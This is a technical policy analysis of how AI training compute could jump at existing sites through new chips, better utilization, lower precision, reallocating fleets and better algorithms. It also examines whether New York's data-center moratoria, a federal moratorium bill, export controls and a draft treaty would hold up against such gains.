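Nvidia advertises much larger gains than any in the table, but they are for inference. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* claims up to 30 times the GB300's output per megawatt on coding agents. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) looked at early results from the cloud company CoreWeave on an older model, DeepSeek R1. Rubin produced about twice as many tokens per megawatt as the GB300 at ordinary speeds and four times as many at around 200 tokens a second per user. A tenfold figure in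 CoreWeave's chart came from comparing Rubin with a GB200 running year-old software. Rubin's memory is more than twice as fast as Blackwell's, which helps inference far more than training.

### Why owners seldom replace working chips

Owners usually gain more by putting new chips in new buildings than by replacing old ones. At SemiAnalysis' retail rental prices of $1.78 an hour for an H100 and $5.00 for a GB300, the 50-megawatt site would bring in about $610 million a year with H100s and $1.05 billion with GB300s, if customers rented every chip all year. Replacing the H100s would therefore add about $440 million a year. Putting the same GB300s in a new building would add the full $1.05 billion, because the H100s would still be rented out.

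The swap is also expensive. Patel and Nishball put a GB200 rack at about $3.9 million with its networking and storage. Even at that price, 333 GB300 racks would cost $1.3 billion, or three years of the extra rent. An owner who couldn't build anywhere else might still make the swap.

An air-cooled H100 hall would also have to be converted to liquid cooling before it could take Rubin systems, which would take four months to a year. Nvidia sells Rubin in eight-GPU servers for standard racks with traditional power supplies, which removes some of the electrical work.

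Increasing a site's compute 3.6-fold equals about 17 months of growth at the recent global rate, but that gain applies only to the site. The new chips are part of the sales that already drive growth in the world's stock, and the old ones can be used elsewhere. Replacing chips matters for the world total mainly when electricity is short, because it lets compute keep growing despite the shortage.

### Where past gains came from

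By 2023, the peak speed of a single Nvidia GPU had risen a thousandfold in about ten years. In a talk that year, Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, credited only a factor of 2.5 to smaller transistors. He credited a factor of 16 to simpler number formats, 12.5 to instructions that do more work at once and 2 to skipping zeros. Power per chip roughly tripled over the same period, and hardly anyone uses the zero-skipping, so the practical gain in computation per joule was closer to 170-fold.

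The largest factor, simpler number formats, is running out. A multiplier's energy use grows roughly with the square of the number of digits it handles, so halving the precision cuts that energy by roughly three quarters. Chips have gone from 32 bits to 16, 8 and now 4. Only two halvings remain before a number is a single bit, and training is already delicate at 4. Rubin can store a model's parameters in about 3 bits each for inference, but according to Ibarra and colleagues it converts them back to 8 bits before multiplying, so the smaller format saves memory but not arithmetic.

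The gain from bigger instructions can't happen again on the same scale either. A processor spends energy fetching and decoding each instruction before it does any arithmetic. By Dally's figures, this overhead was about 20 times the energy of a simple 16-bit multiply-and-add. Newer GPUs have instructions that multiply whole blocks of numbers, which cut the overhead to about a fifth of the energy of the arithmetic. Removing the remaining overhead would improve efficiency by only 20 percent or so. That small remaining gain is also a reason to doubt that a chip with more specialized arithmetic circuits could beat a GPU, which is already fairly specialized, by a factor of ten in training.

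Smaller transistors should keep improving energy efficiency for at least a few more generations. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, says its 2-nanometer process uses 25 to 30 percent less power than its 3-nanometer process at the same speed. A reduction of that size every two or three years gives about a third more operations per joule each time.

Larger packages can also help. Nvidia built the H100 around one large piece of silicon and Blackwell around two, using nearly the same manufacturing process. In SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia Blackwell Perf TCO Analysis*, the 700-watt B100 has 77 percent more 16-bit speed than the 700-watt H100. With the same power spread over twice the silicon, each part can run at a lower voltage, which saves energy. Designers could add more silicon again, and the planned Rubin Ultra has four pieces. However, this approach saves scarce electricity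 by using more factory capacity, which is also scarce.

Rubin combines these choices. Its 8-bit speed is 3.5 times the GB200's because it has 40 percent more cores, circuits twice as wide and a clock 25 percent faster. But its maximum power is also nearly twice as high, at 2,300 watts compared with 1,200. Counting only chip power, Rubin performs about 1.8 times as many 8-bit operations per joule as the GB200, but a sixth fewer 16-bit operations.

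The energy efficiency of leading chips has improved fairly steadily over the longer run. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found that it doubled about every two years. The first H100s shipped in late 2022 and Rubin reached full production in 2026, so the 3.6-fold gain in the 50-megawatt example averages just under 40 percent a year. At that rate, the tenfold improvement that Bostrom imagined from customized chips would take about seven years.

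### Chips that aren't GPUs

A faster jump would probably need a different kind of chip. Most candidates save time and energy by keeping data closer to the circuits that use it. That suits inference better than training, because training does more arithmetic each time it reads a model's parameters and needs far more memory. A common training method stores about 16 bytes per parameter to track how each one is changing, so a model with a trillion parameters needs about 16 terabytes before counting anything else.

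**Wafer-scale chips.** Factories normally cut a silicon wafer into dozens of chips. Cerebras makes nearly the whole wafer into one processor, with 44 gigabytes of memory spread across it, so data rarely leaves the silicon. In 2025 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measured about 2,500 tokens a second per user on Cerebras hardware running Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, more than twice the best result on Blackwell. Cerebras can also train models by storing the parameters in a separate memory system and sending them to the wafer one layer at a time. In 2023 it used this method to train language models with up to 13 billion parameters.

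For a site short of power, operations per joule matter more than speed per user, and the case for Cerebras is weaker on that measure. Cerebras advertises 125 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a system that draws about 23 kilowatts, but that figure includes multiplications by zero, which the chip skips. The number of cores and the clock speed imply a dense 16-bit rate about an eighth as high. At that rate, the system performs 0.7 trillion operations per joule, slightly fewer than an H100 server.

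**On-chip memory.** Groq's chips hold all their data in fast memory on the chip itself, rather than in separate stacks of memory like those around a GPU. Nvidia paid $20 billion to license the technology and now sells it alongside Rubin. According to Hashrate Index, a rack of 256 Groq 3 chips has 128 gigabytes of memory in total and can read it at 40 petabytes a second. A Rubin rack has about 160 times as much memory but reads it at only 1.4 petabytes a second.

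That difference rules out training at the frontier. The 16 terabytes needed to train a trillion-parameter model would take up 125 Groq racks but fit in one Rubin rack. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* describes the Rubin GPU as the "training and inference workhorse" of Nvidia's range. Nvidia projects up to 35 times as much inference per megawatt when Groq racks are added to a Rubin rack, but the best-known independent measurement dates from early 2024, when Artificial Analysis recorded 241 tokens a second on a 70-billion-parameter model running on hundreds of first-generation Groq chips. New software is helping ordinary GPUs catch up on speed. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* reports up to 500 tokens a second per user from a single B200 server running a 744-billion-parameter model.

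**Computing in memory.** d-Matrix puts multipliers inside the memory arrays, so parameters hardly move. The company's own figure is 30,000 tokens a second from one rack on a 70-billion-parameter model. Each card has 2 gigabytes of this memory, and d-Matrix sells the cards only for inference.

Some chips are designed for one kind of model, or even for a single model. Etched, for example, builds the operations of the transformer directly into its circuits. When it announced its Sohu chip in 2024, it claimed 500,000 tokens a second from an eight-chip server running a 70-billion-parameter model. It hadn't shipped any chips at that point, so the figure was closer to a forecast than a measurement. Etched designed Sohu for inference, although a transformer chip could in principle also train transformers.

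Taalas goes further and builds the model's parameters into the chip's wiring. Its first product contains Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, and the company says it produces about 17,000 tokens a second for one user. The chip can't be used for training, because training changes the parameters and these are fixed when the chip is made. At the same density, a trillion-parameter model would need about 125 chips, all of which would become obsolete when a better model came out.

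Optical and analog devices avoid much of the switching that makes digital arithmetic use energy. An optical processor multiplies by dimming or combining beams of light. An analog chip stores each parameter as an electrical resistance and adds by letting the currents through many resistors combine on a wire.

So far, optical and analog chips have measured worse than good digital chips. In 2025 Lightmatter demonstrated an optical processor that ran several small networks at about 65 trillion operations a second on 80 watts, or 0.8 trillion per joule, compared with 1.4 trillion for the H100 chip in 16-bit arithmetic. IBM's analog chip reached 12.4 trillion operations per joule on a speech-recognition model in 2023, which was excellent for its time. Rubin now does about 15 trillion per joule in 4-bit arithmetic at full power, and it can run models tens of thousands of times larger. Researchers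 have trained only small networks on analog hardware, because the devices are noisy and wear out with repeated writing.

None of these designs has shown a large advantage in training per joule. In Epoch AI's 2024 comparison, the most efficient 16-bit chip was Meta's MTIA, an inference chip, at 1.5 times the efficiency of the H100. The new designs could still help training indirectly, because a developer that moved its users to efficient inference chips would have GPUs free to train its next model, though it would first have to buy the inference chips.

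### Better designs don't improve old chips

A factory prints a chip's transistors and wires onto silicon through patterned masks. After that, software can change what the circuits do and how much power they draw, but it can't add new ones. The H100 has no 4-bit arithmetic circuits, for example, so a new 4-bit training method can't double its speed as it might on Blackwell. Engineers can rewire the circuits in some chips after manufacture, but that flexibility makes the chips much less efficient, and developers rarely use them to train large models.

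A small exception is unused hardware already in chips. Nvidia's GPUs since 2020 have been able to double their speed by skipping two of every four parameters, but Chu and colleagues say programmers largely ignored the feature because it made models less accurate. Rubin has a new version that instead skips part of the data passing through the model, and Ibarra and colleagues had seen no finished software for it by July 2026. If someone found a way to use such circuits without losing accuracy, the gain could arrive as fast as a software update, though it would come from a new algorithm rather than a new chip design.

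So a brilliant new design is worth nothing to an existing site until a factory has made the chips.

### From a design to a training run

The table gives rough times for each stage. Some stages overlap, and a new chip normally goes through fabrication twice, first as a prototype and then in volume.

| Stage | Usual time | Main limit in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Design and verification | About 18 months | Checking that the design works |
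| Fabrication | 3 to 5 months | Space on the most advanced production lines |
| Packaging with memory | 1 to 2 months | Supply of fast enough memory |
| Delivery and installation | 3 to 6 months | Power, cooling and construction |
| Software and debugging | Up to a year | Reliability of very large clusters |

Fabrication is slow because a wafer goes through hundreds of steps in sequence, and spending more doesn't shorten them much. More production lines would raise output, but they take years to build. Rubin needs two pieces of silicon, each about as large as the equipment can print.

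Memory has been the most visible problem for Rubin. Each GPU needs eight stacks of HBM4, the newest generation of high-bandwidth memory, mounted beside the processor. Nvidia raised its target for memory bandwidth from 13 to 22 terabytes a second to match a rival chip from AMD, well beyond the industry standard for HBM4. In February 2026 Chu and colleagues reported that suppliers were struggling to meet the target, and expected the first shipments to reach about 20 terabytes a second. They also thought Micron, one of only three major HBM makers, had effectively lost its chance to supply Rubin. Nvidia's current specifications list 19.2 terabytes a second, so it seems to have accepted slower memory in order to ship the chips.

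Nvidia's chief executive said in January that removing the cables from each tray of Rubin chips had cut the tray's assembly time from two hours to five minutes. Cables had been a major point of failure in the Blackwell racks.

Production then takes time to grow. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia shipped about 6,000 H100s in the third quarter of 2022, 260,000 (including the related H200) a year later and 790,000 a year after that. A developer could have refilled one 50-megawatt site with H100s fairly early in that period. Refilling all 96 large AI sites in Epoch AI's data would take longer. They have 15.1 gigawatts for computers, enough for 4.8 million Rubin GPUs. At 800,000 chips a quarter, roughly the H100's best rate and also Broadcom's output of TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, making that many would take a year and a half, even if no chips went to new buildings.

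Installed chips may not be ready for large training runs either. Nvidia announced the GB200 in March 2024. In August 2025 Patel and Nishball wrote that nobody had yet done a large training run on GB200 racks, because the software was immature and the copper connections between the GPUs kept failing. The H100 also took time to reach its potential. On one benchmark, improvements in Nvidia's software alone raised its MFU in 16-bit training from 34 to 54 percent during 2024, the second year after mass deployment began.

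The move to Rubin should go faster than the move to Blackwell because Rubin can run software written for Blackwell. Blackwell couldn't run the most important low-level code for the H100, so engineers had to rewrite it from scratch. Ibarra and colleagues expect another difficult change with Feynman, the generation after Rubin. Moving to an entirely new kind of chip would be even harder for the same reason, which is a good reason to doubt a sudden switch away from GPUs for training.

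### If AI designs the chips

Nvidia's NVCell is a striking example of AI in chip design. When Nvidia moves to a new manufacturing process, it has to redraw its library of standard cells, the 2,500 to 3,000 small circuits from which engineers assemble larger ones. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says AI cuts 10-month, eight-engineer GPU design task to overnight job*, this used to take eight people about ten months. NVCell, which learned by trial and error, does it overnight on one GPU. In Computer Weekly's *Advancing to the next frontier of AI*, Dally says the results are better than the human designs.

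NVCell doesn't necessarily bring Nvidia's chips out ten months sooner, because engineers redraw the cell library once for each manufacturing process, not for each chip, and other teams can work on the rest of the design in the meantime. How much calendar time it saves depends on whether anyone was waiting for the cells, and Nvidia hasn't said whether they were.

Nvidia also uses AI to lay out circuits, compare possible architectures and answer junior engineers' questions. Dally says that for some circuits the AI produces "totally bizarre designs" that are 20 or 30 percent better than human ones. A 25 percent gain in efficiency across a whole chip would equal about three months of ordinary growth in compute. But Dally's figures are for individual circuits, and much of a chip's energy goes into memory and moving data.

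Dally described verification as the "long pole" in the schedule. Engineers have to check that billions of transistors will behave correctly in every situation, because a mistake discovered after fabrication can delay the chip by months. Nvidia hopes that AI can prove designs correct more quickly. This seems realistic, since a computer can check such proofs and AI has improved very fast at mathematics that can be checked this way. According to *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips*, the ambition is to tell a model to design a new GPU and leave it to work for a couple of days, but Dally said in March 2026 that Nvidia was a long way from having AI design a chip without human input.

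Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, expects AI to shorten the whole design cycle from about 18 months to weeks. Even then, the company would have to make a prototype (about five months with packaging), test it (perhaps three), make the chips in volume (another five) and install them (three to six). The total would fall from roughly three years to about a year and a half. If AI made verification so reliable that the company could skip the prototype, the total would be 8 to 11 months, plus the time needed to debug the new cluster. AI might speed up the debugging and some of the factory's planning, but it wouldn't do much to shorten the time a wafer spends in the machines.

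Faster design could matter more by making new chips cheap to try. Companies now pay for a new design only if they expect large sales, so it is hard to justify a chip that suits only one training method. If design cost little, developers could order a chip for each new model architecture and might properly test some less conventional ideas in training. Investors have already put $335 million into Ricursive Intelligence, a startup that wants to automate the whole chip design process.

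Even then, a better design would increase the compute added by new chips without changing the existing stock. If a new design doubled the compute from each wafer and every production line switched to it at once, the world's stock would be 1.5 times its starting size three months after the first new chips arrived, instead of 1.26 times. That would put it about two and a half months ahead in growth. After a year, the stock would be four times its starting size instead of 2.5 times, a lead of six months.

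## How do these gains compare with using and allocating chips differently?

A developer can enlarge a training run far more by moving chips onto it from other work than by cooling or packing chips better. With the chips it was already using at the end of 2025, OpenAI could do a run more than five times as large as any known. Developers can also use better software to get more useful work from each chip, and better algorithms to produce a better model from the same amount of work, again without new equipment.

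### The speed that training leaves unused

Meta reported an MFU of 38 to 43 percent for Llama 3.1 405B, a language model released in 2024 and trained on up to 16,000 H100s. Some newer figures are lower. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21 percent on Nvidia's B300 for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The average was 18 percent including the slow periods after restarts. Each B300 still did more useful work per second than each of Meta's H100s, because its 16-bit peak is more than twice as high. At 21 percent, it did about 470 trillion useful operations a second, compared with around 400 trillion for the H100.

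Reported MFU also depends on which calculations are counted. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) describes a run on 256 of Nvidia's GB200 chips with a reported MFU of 26 percent. To save memory, the chips discarded intermediate results and recalculated them later. MFU normally excludes this repeated work. Including it raised the figure to 33 percent, so about a fifth of the arithmetic was repeated.

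Much of the remaining loss comes from waiting. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the loss from exchanging data at roughly 10 to 15 percent on 64 GPUs. Large models also need a pipeline, in which each group of GPUs handles some of the model's layers and passes its results to the next group. Work goes through the groups in order and then back again, so the last group waits at the start of each batch for work to arrive and at the end for the earlier groups to finish. With four groups, this idle time wastes another 15 to 25 percent. Together the two losses would take between 24 and 36 percent of a run's time. Careless placement can be much worse, since scattering a job at random across a 512-GPU cluster can make it two to three times slower.

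A chip may also be waiting for data from its own memory. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) points out that the usual measure of GPU activity can stay high during these waits while MFU drops, so a cluster that looks fully busy may still be able to run much faster.

At an MFU of 40 percent, perfect software would make a run 2.5 times faster (1 ÷ 0.4). No one will get that much. Some chips can't reach their advertised speed even on a single large multiplication with no other GPU to wait for. *LLMQ* (2025) found that Nvidia's L40S, a cheaper data center GPU, reached only three-quarters of its advertised speed, which would lower the maximum gain from 2.5-fold to 1.9-fold.

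A better guide is the benchmark on which Nvidia's software raised the H100's MFU from 34 to 54 percent during 2024. Raising MFU from 40 to 54 percent would make training 1.35 times as fast, but 1.25 times seems more realistic for a run on tens of thousands of chips. Developers starting near 20 percent might double their speed.

There is probably more room to improve chip utilization in reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practices tasks and learns from its successes. The model spends much of that stage generating text, which leaves much of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes an MFU of 15 to 35 percent for pretraining but at most 20 percent for reinforcement learning in its cost estimates for two Chinese developers.

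### Training with simpler numbers

A developer can also raise a chip's peak speed by training with less precise numbers, if the chip has circuits for them. The H100 supports 8-bit arithmetic, and Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin chips also support 4-bit.

Training in 8-bit precision works at large scale. DeepSeek used it for most of the training of V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, on 14.8 trillion tokens. In trials on smaller models, the loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) stayed within 0.25 percent of the loss from 16-bit training.

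The 4-bit experiments are smaller. The longest run, in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, and its loss stayed close to that of an 8-bit version throughout. Switching to higher precision near the end narrowed the gap. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026) compared several 4-bit methods on models with 8 and 30 billion parameters, trained on up to a trillion tokens. Some layers had to stay in higher precision to recover the lost accuracy, which gives up part of the speed. In *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 160 billion tokens ended with a loss 0.87 to 2.88 percent above the 16-bit result, depending on the method.

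Closing even these small gaps takes a lot more training data. DeepMind's 2022 "Chinchilla" formula predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of training data. For a model and dataset of that size, it implies that closing a 0.87 percent gap takes about a quarter more data, and closing a 2.88 percent gap takes more than double the data.

The speed gain has to exceed that to be worthwhile. On the H100, 8-bit training processed 1.5 times as many tokens per joule as 16-bit, although the chip's peak speed doubled. One would expect that result if two-thirds of the work ran twice as fast and the rest didn't speed up. If 4-bit doubled the speed of that same part again, training would be twice as fast as in 16-bit, or 1.33 times as fast as in 8-bit. After accounting for the extra data needed to reach the same loss, the net gain is about 1.4-fold for 8-bit over 16-bit, and about another 1.1-fold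 for the best 4-bit method. The worst 4-bit method would be slower overall than 16-bit.

These are rough estimates, and developers may already have taken the larger gain. Most don't announce which format they use. Among the MiniMax and Z.ai models that Denain and Wu examined, only MiniMax-M2 was documented as using 8-bit training.

### Moving chips from other work

Developers use most of their chips for work other than training their next flagship model. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of the models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. Final runs also took a minority of research compute spending at Z.ai (12.3 percent) and MiniMax (22.6 percent).

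Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent another $1.8 billion on serving users in 2024, bringing the total to about $6.8 billion. Final runs made up about 7 percent of that. A single run using the whole fleet for a year could have been about 14 times as large as all the final runs combined. In three months, the fleet could have supplied about $1.7 billion worth of compute, or 3.4 times what OpenAI spent on all its final runs that year. The true multiple would be somewhat higher, because experiments leave chips idle more often than a large run does.

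The number of chips gives a more direct estimate. At the end of 2025 OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. By the run identity, running them all for 90 days at 40 percent MFU in 16-bit arithmetic would provide 5.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or 5.6 times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra, the largest known run. That is about 15 months of growth at OpenAI's recent rate of fourfold a year. If that growth has continued, its present fleet could provide nearly 20 times the compute of the Astra run.

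Anthropic seems to have even more room. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Anthropic's chips at the end of 2025 could have done that much computation in about two and a half days, though its largest models may have taken much more, and reinforcement learning would run at a lower MFU. The company's fleet is also growing quickly. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that it spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

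Taking chips away from customers would supply only a small part of the increase. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that less than a third of the company's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to serving customers. Shutting off every customer would therefore increase its research compute by at most half and eliminate nearly all its revenue. Chips already assigned to research are easier to move, since the company can pause an experiment without telling anyone.

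A developer that paused its experiments would lose information about how to train its next model. By putting everything into one run, it would also risk months of work on methods it had tested only at a much smaller scale. It would have to coordinate different kinds of chips in different places, although linked sites can train a model together as if they were one. Even if OpenAI could use only half its end-of-2025 fleet, the run would be 2.8 times the size of Astra's.

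This kind of jump would show up as one unexpectedly large model, not as a rise in Epoch AI's count of chips sold. Epoch AI has warned that available compute has grown faster than the size of training runs, so the runs could suddenly catch up.

### Better algorithms

Better algorithms and data improve a model without using more training compute. Researchers usually express these gains as compute saved, so a twofold gain means reaching the same ability with half the compute.

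Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using public methods and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better model designs and training methods reduced it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, the total reduction is about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

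The experiments used at most 10¹⁹ FLOP, about a hundred-millionth of the compute for GPT-6 Astra, so the gains may differ for large models. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many algorithms help little in small runs and much more in large ones. A jump in compute can therefore also make existing algorithms more valuable.

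Progress at OpenAI has recently been much faster, judging by figures that its chief scientist published in November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). They show the log-perplexity of the company's models, which is their loss on a fixed set of text not seen in training, in this case OpenAI's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis by the evaluation group METR, that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has fallen by 0.156 a year since. At the old pace, that one-year improvement would have taken about seven years.

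Part of the acceleration may come from using more compute. In *gw's Shortform*, forum user gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research and a stock of available compute at about the same time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, likewise notes that the loss figures barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. If gw is right, the recent acceleration is a small version of the jump that a hardware overhang makes possible, and the pace should slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog. The loss figures alone can't show how much of the acceleration came from compute and how much from algorithms.

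They also cover only part of a model's training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), points out that pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had about the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their scores on a general capability index as 127 and 149.

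Loss can also improve faster than measured ability. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader capability indices show no break in trend like the one in OpenAI's loss. The sevenfold acceleration is therefore good evidence about pretraining at one company, but it doesn't mean that AI as a whole is improving seven times faster.

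### Ranking the gains

The table ranks the gains roughly by how much each could add to one developer's training run. The figure for algorithms is the compute saved in a year.

| Source of gain | Likely size | Time to take effect | What outsiders could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving chips from other work | 3- to 6-fold (OpenAI, end of 2025) | Days to weeks | Little, unless customers lose service |
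| New chips in an existing site | 1.6- to 3.6-fold | Months to over a year | Purchases, deliveries, building work |
| Better algorithms and data | About 1.9-fold a year, perhaps faster now | Days to months once found | Almost nothing before release |
| Better utilization | 1.25- to 1.35-fold; double for poor setups | Weeks to a year | Perhaps a higher power draw |
| Lower precision | 1.4-fold for 8-bit; another 1.1-fold for 4-bit | The next training run | Almost nothing |
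| Better site cooling and use of spare power, plus more chips | 1.12-fold | Months | Deliveries and building work |
| Higher power limits with better cooling | 1.05- to 1.15-fold | Minutes to months | A higher power draw |
| Better cooling within present power limits | Up to 1.05-fold | Months | Building work |
| Denser packing | Usually none | Weeks to a year | Deliveries and building work |

Moving chips from many separate experiments to one enormous training run is the largest of the fast gains and among the hardest to see from outside. A building can draw about the same power either way, although a detailed power meter might show that all the chips had started working and waiting in unison. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report how they divide their compute. Outsiders would learn much more from those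 reports than from a satellite picture of the site.

Some of these gains multiply. Using the whole OpenAI fleet and raising its MFU from 40 to 50 percent would allow a run about seven times the size of Astra's (5.6 × 1.25). If a better algorithm also halved the compute needed, that run would be equivalent to one about 14 times the size of Astra's. Better site cooling and better chip cooling would together add less than 20 percent, even if new chips were added to use the freed power.

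The gains from lower precision and better utilization overlap because both depend on how long chips spend waiting. The 8-bit runs on H100s were only 1.5 times as fast despite a doubled peak, so MFU, measured against the new peak, fell by a quarter. Faster links between chips would make lower precision more useful because chips would spend less of each step waiting.

Other gains draw on the same electricity. A chip uses more power when it is busier or has a higher power limit. If a site has no spare power, its owner would have to choose between using the watts saved by better cooling to add chips and using them to run the existing chips harder.

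## Which rules depend on the size of today's facilities, and would they survive a jump?

Limiting a site's power only loosely limits its compute, because new chips can more than triple the 8-bit arithmetic the site does on the same electricity. Limits on chips work better if a fast chip counts as several slow ones, and limits on the compute in a training run don't depend on the facility's size. Better cooling would weaken any of these limits much less than new chips would, and denser packing would hardly affect them.

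| Rule or proposal | What it measures | Limit | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York executive order | Site power | 50 MW | In force since July 2026 |
| New York legislature's bill | Site power | 20 MW | Passed in June 2026, unsigned in early September |
| Federal moratorium bill | AI use, or power plus rack density or cooling type | "At scale", or over 20 MW with 20 kW racks or liquid cooling | In committee |
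| Draft treaty on superintelligence | Chips and training compute | 16 H100-equivalents unmonitored; 10²⁴ FLOP per run | Proposal by researchers |
| US export controls | Chip speed, and speed per area of silicon | A score of 4,800, or 1,600 for dense chips | In force since 2023, with later changes |
| EU AI Act | Training compute | 10²⁵ FLOP | Applies since August 2025 |

### Limits on power

In July 2026 New York became the first US state to pause the construction of large data centers. Beveridge & Diamond's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that Governor Kathy Hochul's order tells the state's environmental agency to stop reviewing incomplete permit applications for building or expanding sites that use, or could use, at least 50 megawatts. The order exempts sites that mainly serve manufacturing, research, education or medical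 care. (AI developers spend most of their compute on research, but the state would probably not read the exemption that generously.)

The pause has no fixed end date. According to *New York Imposes One-Year Moratorium On Data Center Construction* (Kosek and Lee, 2026), it lasts until another state agency finishes an environmental review, which is due within 12 months. Local permits can go ahead in the meantime, and nothing in the text stops the state from renewing permits for projects already under construction.

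Because the order works through state environmental permits, it affects only changes that need such a permit. New backup generators and large water withdrawals usually do. Replacing a building's H100s with Rubin chips on the same power supply might require neither, but would raise the site's 8-bit computing rate about 3.6-fold. A more efficient cooling plant would also let the site run more computers without drawing more power from the grid.

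The order also allows new sites just under the limit. At a PUE of 1.2, a 49-megawatt site could run about 32,000 H100s, or enough Rubin chips to match roughly 114,000 H100s in 8-bit arithmetic.

The order can still serve its intended purpose. As Randolph (2026) explains in *Why New York State put giant data centers on hold*, the state wants to study energy demand, water, air pollution, noise and the effects on disadvantaged communities. Megawatts are a sensible measure for most of these. New York did not set out to limit AI training, and a site that triples its compute on the same electricity puts no extra strain on the grid.

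The state legislature had already passed a stricter bill, which would halt state permits for one year for new data centers with a peak demand of 20 megawatts or more (Davis Polk, *New York State enacts data center moratorium*, 2026). Assembly member Anna Kelles, who wants the governor to sign the bill, argues that sites below 50 megawatts can still do significant economic and environmental harm (Kelles, *Data Center Moratorium Executive Order Response*). The bill was still unsigned on September 2 (Hughes, *Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul*, 2026).

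This bill does cover existing sites, but in a way that could increase their compute. Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* explains that an existing site must pay for community benefits if it undergoes a "major expansion", defined as adding at least 20 megawatts of load. The bill also sets energy-efficiency goals for new and existing data centers. If a 100-megawatt site met such a goal by cutting its PUE from 1.4 to 1.1, its computers could use 91 megawatts instead of 71. The owner would gain almost 20 megawatts for AI chips without adding any load.

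### A bill that covers upgrades

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a national moratorium, partly because of the danger of AI itself. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would halt "the construction or upgrading" of AI data centers until Congress passes laws on AI safety, jobs, electricity prices and the environment. The Senate version went to committee in March and the House version in June, according to LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). The proposal was unlikely to advance in either chamber, according to an Associated Press story published by PBS, *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026).

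A site counts as an AI data center if its owner uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale". It also counts if it has more than 20 megawatts of capacity and either uses liquid cooling or can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack.

The technical test would catch nearly all large sites with recent AI hardware, but an owner could get around it. An air-cooled rack with two H100 servers draws about 20 kilowatts, so the owner could put one server in each rack and install wiring that limits each rack to, say, 15 kilowatts. This would work even for air-cooled B300 servers, which draw about 14 kilowatts each. The hall would need more floor space but could do the same computing.

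The words "at scale" close that gap. They are vague, and the bill gives no number, so courts or regulators would have to decide what they mean. But the vagueness has an advantage here, since there is no numerical threshold that someone could stay under by using better chips.

"Upgrading" is the most important word in the bill for intensity gains. The bill counts equipment and server racks as part of a data center, so replacing H100 racks with Rubin racks would almost certainly be an upgrade, and fitting cold plates probably would be too. It is much less clear whether an operator could raise its chips' power limits in software, or replace a failed chip with a faster model because the old one is no longer made. *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a press release from her office, describes a ban on the "expansion" of existing sites. If a court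 read "upgrading" to mean only expansion, a chip swap in a building of the same size might be legal.

Enforcement is another weak point. The bill requires quarterly reports on each site's energy, water, heat output, cooling chemicals and noise, among other things, but not on the number or type of its chips. A chip swap could leave all the reported figures about the same. The Secretary of Energy could find out through inspections or subpoenas, but adding chips to the reports would be simpler.

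### The treaty draft's limit on chips

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to prevent the development of superintelligence, has published a draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would find the world's AI chips and monitor their use. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The coalition would also prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and it would have to approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP.

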